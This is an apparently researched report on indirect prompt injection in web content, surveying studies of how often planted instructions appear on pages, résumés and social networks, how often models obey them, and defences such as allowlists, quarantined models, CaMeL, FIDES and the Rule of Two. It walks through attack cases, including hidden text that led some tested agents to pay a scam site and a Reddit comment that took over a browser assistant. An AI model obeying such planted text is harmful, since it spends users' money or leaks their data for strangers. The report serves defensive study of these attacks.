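Many of these people aren't attackers in the usual sense. They run websites and object to AI companies collecting their text, so they try to spoil what the companies' software produces from it. Others want to catch machines that pose as people. For example, an employer may plant a request for an odd phrase in a job advert and reject any application that contains the phrase.

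Only 13 instructions were attempts to steal data, such as a system prompt or secret keys. Far more were promotional, including 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 attempts to make hiring software favour a particular candidate.

Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 standard wordings accounted for 95% of the instructions, and that 99% tried to replace the model's current task outright. They suggest that defences should start with these patterns. That is reasonable for the text they found, but the 99% partly reflects how they searched, because many of their search phrases were orders to abandon the current task. They acknowledge that their method can miss instructions that are implicit, disguised or in other languages. An attacker who follows the trend OpenAI describes, towards text that resembles social engineering, might not use any of the 3,963 search phrases. The search would also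 have missed the 13-word advertisements in the Cornell study.

The instructions were also least common on the 10,000 most visited domains and most common on those ranked between 100,000th and millionth, although job boards and shops had higher rates than other sites even near the top of the ranking. An assistant that mostly reads well-known sites would therefore encounter them at less than the overall rate.

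### How long they had been there

The researchers looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93% of the pages already contained a planted instruction three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier.

These figures show that much of the text was old, but not how likely new text is to survive. The researchers started with pages that still had a planted instruction in October 2025, so their sample left out anything moderators had deleted by then.

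In January 2026, the team reloaded the pages that had instructions in ordinary HTML elements and found that about 34% of those instructions were gone. Some had been in listings that had since closed, and others in forms or text that the site had changed. Only 5% were still there and visible to a person, while 59% were there but hidden by styling or layout. A commenter usually can't hide text this way, which fits the finding that operators wrote most of it.

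### Did models follow them?

The team randomly selected 100 different instructions, each from a different page, and tested them by asking 13 models to summarise those pages. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The team checked every answer by hand.

| Format | What the model received | Followed the planted instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
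| Plain text | The page's words without HTML | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | The page's words and markup | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | An outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The rates probably differ because HTML, unlike plain text, contains clues that someone has hidden a passage. Many trials failed because the HTML was too long for the model, but these failures explain little of the gap. Leaving out the failed trials raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%, and the snapshot had the same low rate with few failures.

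Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the instructions in 4.2% of trials overall and 8% with plain text. The overall rate was 0.6% for medium-sized models, 1.2% for large ones and 0.6% for two commercial models, including GPT-5.4. The commercial models pointed out the planted text most often, in 25% of trials. In six trials, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway.

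The rates may understate how often a model follows an instruction that reaches it. Plain text taken from a page doesn't normally include HTTP headers or HTML comments, so some of the 100 instructions may never have reached the models. The models could only write summaries, so an instruction could at most spoil a summary. The trials can't show whether an agent would have sent an email or made a payment.

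### Google's scan

Google published a similar investigation in the same month, also using Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. Google used software to search for common phrases, then used its Gemini model to check whether each passage seemed out of place on the page. People reviewed the results.

The team found many pranks, such as instructions to change an assistant's tone, and some requests that would have helped readers, such as adding context to a summary. Businesses had asked assistants to recommend them over competitors, in one case with text apparently written by an automated marketing tool. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finished loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google didn't see significant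 numbers of the more advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025.

The scan did find that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But the company gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If it counted pages, one operator who added a line to every page of a large site could account for much of the rise. The increase is weak evidence of a trend, though it fits the company's expectation that such attacks will grow.

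Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that forbid automated collection. This excludes most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X, but not blogs, forums and their comments. Both scans therefore have the poorest coverage of the large social platforms, where anyone with a free account can write and many people may read what they post. Google acknowledged that people had seen planted instructions on social media, and it promised a separate study of them. As of the end of September 2026, that study doesn't seem to have come out.

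### Reports from security companies

Three companies have published examples of planted instructions from live websites. They have a commercial interest in the threat because they sell protection against it, but they also have data that academic researchers lack.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. The paper describes 12 cases, including a fake betting site with instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official one and a page designed to make agents pay for running shoes. The most common aim in its data was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI moderation (9.5%). The paper doesn't give the number of pages behind these percentages.

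Unit 42's most elaborate example was a page advertising "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts, most of them hidden from visitors, to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. A heading in the report calls this the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but Unit 42 also writes that it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working.

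Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker tells the AI to do, not by whether the attack could succeed. It therefore gives a critical rating to an instruction on a website for AI systems to delete their databases, although few assistants that read the page could delete a database.

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by Forcepoint in April 2026, Sewani describes ten examples as evidence that attackers are actively using the technique. Some look malicious, such as detailed instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Others may be jokes or protests, such as a request for a poem about corn, or instructions for AI systems to credit the site's author and keep repeating the word "cows".

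A third page included a demand for a secret key, but also an instruction to the AI system not to reveal "the flag". Sewani classifies this as an attempt to steal keys, but it may have been a puzzle, because a flag in hacking competitions is the hidden answer that players must find. He also thinks the same wording on several sites points to organised tools, but site owners who copied a joke from one another would leave the same evidence. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

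The strongest evidence of criminal intent comes from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), which describes two campaigns. In the first, criminals set up a website that posed as software documentation and filled it with search terms so that it would rank highly. They used hidden text to tell AI agents that a $3 licence key was needed to fix an error, and the page offered both agents and human visitors payment by card or cryptocurrency. In the second, a site impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency investment tracker, and used hidden text to tell AI systems to rank the site first.

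Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a closed test environment with 26 different models. On the first site, four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the second, none of the 26 trusted the fake site when they could compare it with the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each misjudged the fake in one of two set-ups. The company doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so a model that didn't pay might still pay occasionally.

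The criminals planted the text on their own sites, but they also used GitHub, which is open to anyone. They had ten code repositories there that linked to their pages. Li and colleagues used Reddit posts in much the same way.

These three reports share some examples, so adding their lists together would count some pages twice. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the page with the $5,000 request, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list the running-shoe page.

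### Has anyone lost money?

None of the three companies identifies a victim. The cryptocurrency wallet in the first Zscaler campaign had received payments, but SC Media reports that none were for the $3 the site requested. They may have come from earlier scams. Card payments wouldn't appear in the wallet, so there may still have been losses. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the criminals may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within typical agents' spending limits. Victims might also not notice a $3 payment.

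Some later accounts of this campaign overstate the evidence. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, refers to "financial losses". The summary is AI-generated, and the Zscaler report it describes documents no such losses. Anyone who uses databases like this to count incidents could mistake a laboratory test for a theft.

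The attack on Cline, which started with a GitHub issue, is still the clearest case of real damage from a stranger's text. No comparable case has come to light for an ordinary post or comment on a social network. The attacks on Comet and ChatGPT were demonstrations by researchers.

### Résumés, profiles and social networks

Planted text is much more common in some kinds of writing than the web scans suggest. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports an analysis of 196,682 résumés, about 1% of which contained injected text. Walsh also mentions that white text on a white background, an old trick for deceiving search engines, has turned up in a US court filing.

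A résumé is a more attractive place to plant instructions than a forum comment, because the applicant can be fairly sure that software will read it, knows what the software has been asked to decide, and may get an interview if the instructions work. The analysis doesn't show how often this worked.

LinkedIn biographies are similar, because recruiters use AI tools to read them and draft messages. In 2025, Cameron Mattis, who worked at the payments company Stripe, put a request for a flan recipe in his biography. He later shared an email, apparently from a recruiter, that included a flan recipe. This is only an anecdote, but a rare example of text on a large social platform that seems to have influenced a stranger's AI system.

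People also post instructions in reply to accounts they suspect are bots, hoping the bot will obey and reveal itself. Khodayari and colleagues found 151 instructions aimed at social media bots, on 59 pages and 31 hosts. Such a reply is close to direct injection, since its author is talking to the bot, but the bot works for whoever set it up, and the author is a stranger to that person. If the bot obeys, its response shows that public replies reach its context and can control what it does next.

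Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which write and read its posts. In *moltbook-agent-social-ai-prompt-injection-dataset*, a student publishing as DavidTKeane scanned its text for planted instructions and at first detected them in 9.87% of it. After he corrected his scanner, the rate fell to 1.48%. If both scans covered the same text, about 85% of the original detections were mistakes. Agents on Moltbook probably discuss instructions and prompts often, which would make false alarms likely. The lower figure is one person's estimate and could change again if the scanner is corrected further.

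### Why are cheap attacks so rarely seen?

Researchers have found few attacks through posts and comments, even though anyone may be able to plant an instruction for a few cents. This may be because the attacks are unprofitable, because scans miss them, or because they are in places nobody has searched.

A low payoff explains much of the pattern. Planted text appears in about 1% of résumés but on only one archived web page in 124,000. These rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference is so large that motive probably contributes to it. A job applicant knows who will read the text and what a success is worth. A commenter who wants to steal money doesn't know whether an assistant will read the comment or, if one does, whether it could send him money. As the break-even calculation showed, a cheap account doesn't remove these uncertainties.

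Poor detection is certainly part of the explanation, but probably not the largest part on the archived web. Even if the search by Khodayari and colleagues missed 99 out of every 100 affected pages, there would be about 970,000 of them, which is still fewer than one page in 1,000. But a few well-written instructions on pages that assistants often read could do more harm than thousands of demands for random numbers, and the well-written ones are the hardest to find.

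Missing data is the most serious problem in judging how common attacks are on social platforms. A low rate of injections on old blogs and small forums is weak evidence about Reddit or X, where posts are newer and have more readers, and accounts are easier to replace. Victims may not notice an attack, and a company that does notice may have no reason to publish it. The platforms could search their own posts, including deleted ones. AI companies could go further and count how often their assistants read suspicious text and how often they obeyed it. Either would be more informative than another scan of Common Crawl.

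Until then, a security team has to choose a placement figure for each source by judging who would gain from writing there. User-written instructions appeared on about one in nine million of the archived pages, which is a reasonable starting point for comments on an obscure blog. The 1% assumed for customer reviews in the shopping example is far higher. But sellers who know that AI assistants compare their products have a motive much like a job applicant's, so 1% might not be too high for the descriptions they write.

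## What should an assistant be allowed to do after reading strangers' text?

A developer who knows who can write to each source can keep some strangers' text away from the model, or limit what the assistant does after reading it. Most products need both, because users often ask for text that strangers wrote.

### Lists of trusted sites

The simplest control is a list of sites the assistant may open. It stops attackers who plant instructions on their own sites, such as the fake documentation site that Zscaler found. Site operators wrote about four fifths of the planted instructions in the study by Khodayari and colleagues, so the list covers much of the problem on the open web. It needn't be enormous, because half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, according to an estimate that Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) cite in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security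 Guarantees*. They suggest that the browser or the user could keep a list of trusted domains and rely on weaker defences elsewhere.

A list of trusted sites fails when one of them lets strangers write on it, because approving the site means approving everyone with an account there. Many people would include Reddit, yet a Reddit comment was enough to take over Comet's assistant. Sites also load material from other companies. Iqbal cites research that found such third parties on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 on the thousand most popular sites.

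A developer can make the entries narrower, for example by approving a marketplace's delivery pages but not its product pages. This works if strangers' text has its own web address, but the kettle's price and its reviews are at the same address. An entry can also become dangerous later, as the expired domain on Salesforce's list did. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that hand-made allowlists fail silently when someone slips an instruction into a bug report or an email.

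### Removing or isolating what strangers wrote

The assistant's software could instead open the page and remove the parts that strangers wrote. A user who wants the price or the delivery date would lose nothing, but one who wants to know whether the kettle is noisy would lose the best evidence, since the manufacturer is unlikely to mention noise.

Nikolić and colleagues propose a way to use the reviews without showing them to the agent. Their software replaces each user-written part of a page with a placeholder, such as "review". To get information about a review, the agent sends a question to a second, quarantined model, which reads the review. The agent must specify the type of answer in advance: true or false, a number, a date or one option from a fixed list. The software rejects any other answer, so a written instruction in a review can't reach the agent.

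Suppose the agent asks whether each of 200 reviewers found the kettle quiet. The quarantined model handles each review separately, so an instruction to call every review positive can change only the answer about the review that contains it. That moves the share of reviewers who found the kettle quiet by at most half a percentage point. Someone who posts 40 fake reviews among the 200 can move it by up to 20 points, but they could do the same without injecting instructions, by lying about the kettle.

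The researchers tested this on ten websites they had built and on GitLab, with agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On the ten sites, the agents completed about as many tasks with the protection as without it. A strengthened version of the WASP attacks never succeeded. The median cost of a task rose by between 5% and 84%, though about 15% of tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the agent had less clutter to handle.

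The agents lost some usefulness on GitLab, where some of the 41 tasks required free text. No number or date can answer "What new feature is this issue requesting?" For these tasks, the researchers let the quarantined model return a written answer if the user approved it first. The agents then did as well as unprotected ones, but the user had to spot any attack in the text.

The quarantined model can also give a false answer of the right type. Suppose the agent checks ten sellers for one that offers a two-year guarantee. A planted instruction could make the model answer "true" for a seller who doesn't offer it, and the agent would buy from that seller. Nikolić and colleagues call this selection hijacking. They suggest asking about all the sellers in parallel and treating several positive answers as a possible sign of tampering, although several sellers may really offer the guarantee.

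All of this depends on knowing which parts of the page strangers wrote. The researchers marked these parts by hand on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, using 15 to 30 rules per site. They also had a language model write the rules from pages with all the text removed, so that no planted instruction could influence it. Of the groups of page elements that either the researchers or the model marked as untrusted, the model missed none on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab.

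A single missed element can matter if an attacker can write to it. According to Iqbal, one mislabelled element raised the attack success rate against this defence from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a prompting-based defence. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* also warns that one missed region breaks the safety guarantee of a system that hides user-written text.

INTACT, Iqbal's system for showing the model one page element at a time, depends less on such labels. He added attacks to 1,091 real webpages, and 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. The most these could do was trigger a request for the user's consent. Isolating the elements disrupted 3.7% of tasks. But Iqbal's attackers are outside companies whose material appears on a page, so the results don't show how well INTACT would handle a link in a customer's review, which it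 normally attributes to the marketplace.

### Could sites label the text themselves?

Sites usually know which parts of their pages come from users, so they could label those parts. A site can already add the label `rel="ugc"` to a link in a comment or forum post to mark it as posted by a user, so that search engines needn't treat it as the site's endorsement. The label doesn't cover the surrounding words, and a planted instruction may contain no link, so an assistant's software could use the label only as a partial guide to where user-written text is.

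No label for AI readers seems to be in general use. Nikolić and colleagues called for one in July 2026, and *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a web-wide standard for declaring where content came from and how much human oversight it had. OpenAI asks site owners to add accessibility labels to help its Atlas browser use their pages more reliably, but these labels describe the parts of a page, not who wrote them. Iqbal doubts that a defence should wait for sites to act. Sites have been slow to adopt even established protections such as Content Security Policy, which lets a site restrict the code that runs on its pages.

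If a standard appears, an assistant can usually accept a label marking text as user-written, since a false one would only make it more cautious. It shouldn't automatically accept a label marking text as official, because a scam site could put that label on all its text.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some planted text will get through, and adaptive attacks have defeated most of the filters meant to catch it. Microsoft's rule of thumb for developers is that an attacker with a prompt injection can make an agent do anything the user could. Two simple rules help developers decide which combinations of abilities are too dangerous.

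The first comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns against combining three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

An assistant that reads public comments is exposed to strangers' text, so its developer needs to remove either its access to private data or its ability to send data out. Comet's assistant had all three, because it could read Gmail, read a stranger's comment and reply to it. Willison notes that companies have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the ways an assistant can send data out. He adds that companies can't protect users who themselves combine tools from different sources.

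The trifecta covers only data theft. If a comment persuades an agent to delete a file or buy an expensive kettle, the attacker may not have learned anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such actions too. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
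- C: it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" includes deleting a file, making a payment or posting a message. An agent that needs all three properties must not act without supervision by a person or another reliable check. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of state changes.

The two rules give different results for some versions of the shopping assistant:

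| What it can do besides reading public reviews | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions while logged out | Incomplete | May act alone |
| Read the user's email and answer questions, with no way to send data out | Incomplete | May act alone |
| Send questions to sellers while logged out | Incomplete | May act alone |
| Charge a stored card, without access to private data | Incomplete | Needs supervision |
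| Read and send the user's email | Complete | Needs supervision |

Passing both rules doesn't make an assistant safe. A planted review could make the assistant in the third row send hundreds of abusive messages to sellers, and even the one in the first row might recommend a bad kettle. Meta presents its rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says the rule doesn't deal with misinformation in an agent's answers.

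An agent can move between configurations during a task. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet, then loses its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The shopping assistant could read reviews while logged out, then lose its ability to send anything before it searches the user's email for a receipt. Starting a new session for the payment would also remove the reviews from the context. But a summary carried over from the old session might still contain a reviewer's words, which is the problem of second-order writing.

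The Rule of Two is inconvenient for a product meant to read reviews and then buy something. Meta accepts that some popular uses won't fit the rule well, such as background tasks where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

### Tracking where each piece of data came from

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, try to let an agent have all three properties while controlling which data can influence which actions. Both use a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* explains that this keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

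Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the kettle that reviewers call the quietest and email its name to Ana:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no reviews, and writes a short program for the whole task.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the reviews.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the reviews and returns the kettle's name.
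4. The interpreter stores the name with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a policy that checks the action, its details and their tags, then allows or blocks it.

If a review contains an instruction to forward the user's receipts, it can't add that step, because the program already exists. It can change only the name the quarantined model returns. A policy could let text from reviews appear in the body of the email but require the recipient's address to come from the user's contacts.

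Checking an action's details in this way also guards against attacks that change one detail of a legitimate action, which CounterSteer is weak against. Russinovich recommends controls of this kind.

CaMeL has practical drawbacks. It checks a policy only when the program is about to use a tool, so an agent may do a lot of work before the last step fails. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that checks the whole program before it runs and, if the program breaks a rule, asks the model to repair it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features of the restricted Python used for CaMeL's programs make it hard to guarantee in advance where information will flow.

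FIDES, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other can list who may read it. When the agent combines pieces of data, the result is trusted only if every piece is trusted (the low-water-mark rule), and only people who may read every piece may read the result. FIDES doesn't require a complete program at the start.

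Suppose a review is untrusted and readable by anyone, while the user's home address is trusted and readable only by the user and the marketplace. A message based on both is untrusted, and only the user and the marketplace may read it. A policy can then block the agent from sending it to anyone else.

An ordinary agent with these labels would lose permission to take important actions as soon as it read a review. FIDES can avoid this by storing the review in a variable and giving the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it in a restricted format. If the planning model has to read the review itself, its context becomes untrusted and the policies limit what it can do next.

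Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, where it stopped every attack when given suitable policies. Every design they tested, including FIDES, let some attacks through when run without policy checks, so hiding the text alone wasn't enough.

With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Its extra components reduced the number of tasks it completed by 6.3% when the policies were switched off. These are Microsoft's results for its own system. The protection FIDES gives depends less on the wording of an attack than a filter's does, and much more on correct labels and policies. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026.

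Some tasks remain difficult for both systems. If the user asks an agent to follow the repair steps in a forum answer, those steps have to influence what it does. If a reviewer lies about how noisy a kettle is, the agent can store the lie with an accurate label and still repeat it to the user.

### Limits on where a browser agent can go

A browser can impose simpler limits without tracking every piece of data. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design with two sets of sites for each task. The agent may only read sites in the first set, but may also click and type on sites in the second. A separate component that receives no untrusted web content decides whether a new site is relevant to the task.

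This design would probably have stopped the attack on Comet, because summarising a Reddit thread doesn't require opening the user's Gmail or posting a reply. But Chrome's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) states that Chrome limits agents to sites relevant to the task, but doesn't mention a separate set of sites for reading.

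Chrome also has a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. This model receives a description of the action but not the page's text, so a comment on the page can't reach it directly. Chrome also restricts model-written web addresses to known, public ones, which makes it harder to hide private data in an address.

Limits on sites don't stop an attack that stays on one site. A planted review might steer the agent towards a different kettle on the same marketplace, and the second model might approve the purchase because the user did ask for a kettle. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) reports a similar problem with a system that sorts tools offered by websites into three levels of trust. The system's origin check couldn't reject an attacker operating from the same origin as the legitimate tools, because every tool registered there received valid credentials.

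Outside material can also pass as the site's own. Chrome hides embedded frames that come from sites unrelated to the task, but Iqbal points out that this doesn't cover text that another company's script writes directly into the page.

Logging the agent out of the user's accounts is a cruder limit but often more effective. Meta suggests running a research agent in a browser without the user's saved sessions. Chaikin and Sahib question whether a browser needs access to email to summarise a Reddit discussion. They recommend keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that users can't start it by accident.

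In the shopping example, disconnecting the mailbox removes about 97% of the exposure, even though the assistant obeys planted instructions just as often. The assistant can then no longer search for an old receipt. A fully logged-out assistant also couldn't use the stored card, but it could still find a kettle for the user to buy.

### Do users check what they approve?

Chrome's agent asks for confirmation before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before signing in with a saved password. It also tries to ask before making a purchase or sending a message. Chaikin and Sahib think a browser should always ask just before it sends an email.

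Little direct evidence shows that people read these requests carefully. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and Meta says its rule could fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning. Invariant Labs reported that many Claude Desktop users choose "always allow". These are reasons for concern, but none measures how often people notice a malicious request.

Some products now require user approval less often. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans for its coding agent. Auto mode lets many actions go ahead without the user's approval. The change shows that Anthropic was willing to rely less on approval requests, but not whether users had been checking them.

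How often an agent asks for approval probably affects how carefully users check each request. If an agent asks 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user will see a malicious one about every 200 days, and by then approving requests will be a habit. Developers can reduce the number of requests by having the agent ask only about actions with serious consequences, or about parts of a page that came from outsiders, as INTACT does.

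The request also has to contain the information the user needs. A careful user can notice a stranger's address if the request shows an email's full text and recipient, but can't tell from a kettle and its price that a planted review influenced the choice. A company could test the design of its requests by occasionally proposing a harmless but clearly wrong action to volunteers and counting how many approve it.

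### Is all outside text equally hostile?

Security researchers disagree about whether an assistant should trust some outside text more than the rest. Chaikin and Sahib would always treat a page's contents as untrusted. This rule is simple and avoids the mistakes a developer might make when ranking sources.

Other proposals distinguish between sources. Meta suggests that an email agent could read only messages from trustworthy senders, and that an internal coding agent could filter its sources by who wrote them. Nikolić and colleagues trust a site's honest owner but not its visitors. Nikolaou and colleagues use four levels, from highest to lowest: text fixed in the program, the user's input, data from outside tools, and the quarantined model's output. These levels depend on how the data arrived, so a newspaper editor's text and an anonymous commenter's could have the same rank.

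A compromised site is a difficult case for graded trust. Suppose an intruder changes a kettle maker's support page and adds an instruction to install a malicious program. An assistant that ranks the manufacturer highly might install it without asking. One that distrusts all outside text would require the same approval as it would for an instruction in a forum post. The defences of both Nikolić and Iqbal assume an honest site, so their guarantees don't cover this attack. Breaking into a site takes more effort than posting a comment, but the attacker gains more from it if assistants trust the site.

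Distrusting outside text has drawbacks even when the text is harmless. Suppose a kettle's owner explains in a forum that holding a button for ten seconds clears an error. An assistant that distrusts all outside text equally can still read this answer and repeat it to the user. If the user wants the assistant to change a setting in the kettle's app, it should ask first. It would also have to ask before following the manufacturer's manual, which is a nuisance if the manual is genuine. A graded system could follow the manual without asking, but it might discard the forum answer and leave the user without help.

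Whether to believe a text is a separate question from whether to obey it. Knowing who could have written a text helps an assistant judge whether its claims are true and whether to read it in isolation. That knowledge is much weaker evidence that the text should be able to authorise a payment. A cautious default would therefore let no outside text authorise an action with serious consequences, and would use grades only to add restrictions.

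This default will be too strict in places. If the assistant asks users to approve every action, they may stop reading the requests, which would make the rule less safe. Graded trust makes more sense when the system can verify who wrote each document, as with code that only a company's employees can edit, and the agent's action is easy to reverse. Even then, an employee may have pasted in a stranger's words.

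### What platforms can do, and why they might not

Platforms know more about who wrote each part of a page than an assistant can work out from the finished page. They could add machine-readable labels to every post and comment, including display names and titles. They could also keep text from brand-new accounts out of the data they supply to AI companies until a moderator has had time to see it, and search existing posts for instructions aimed at assistants. The labelling would take fairly little work, judging by the 15 to 30 rules per site that Nikolić and colleagues needed.

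Labelling user-written text would mostly benefit people other than the site that does it. If a comment hijacks somebody's browser, the browser's user is harmed, and the public will probably blame the company that made the browser. Perplexity had to answer for the flaw in Comet, although the comment was on Reddit. A forum also has a reason to avoid labels, because nearly all of its text comes from users and assistants might respond by ignoring the whole site.

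Shops have a different incentive. If assistants discard labelled reviews, they'll read the shop's own sales text and miss the complaints, which would benefit a shop with bad products. A shop whose own chatbot reads its reviews has a better reason to label them, since an attack could embarrass the shop or send its customers to a rival.

AI companies can influence these incentives through how their assistants treat labelled text. If an assistant reads labelled comments in isolation and still cites them, a forum that labels its text loses little. Browser makers could also ask for fewer confirmations on sites with reliable labels, which would give shops a commercial reason to add labels. The browser would still have to ask before any action that the site's own text could not safely influence, because labelling the reviews doesn't stop an intruder who can change the rest of the page.
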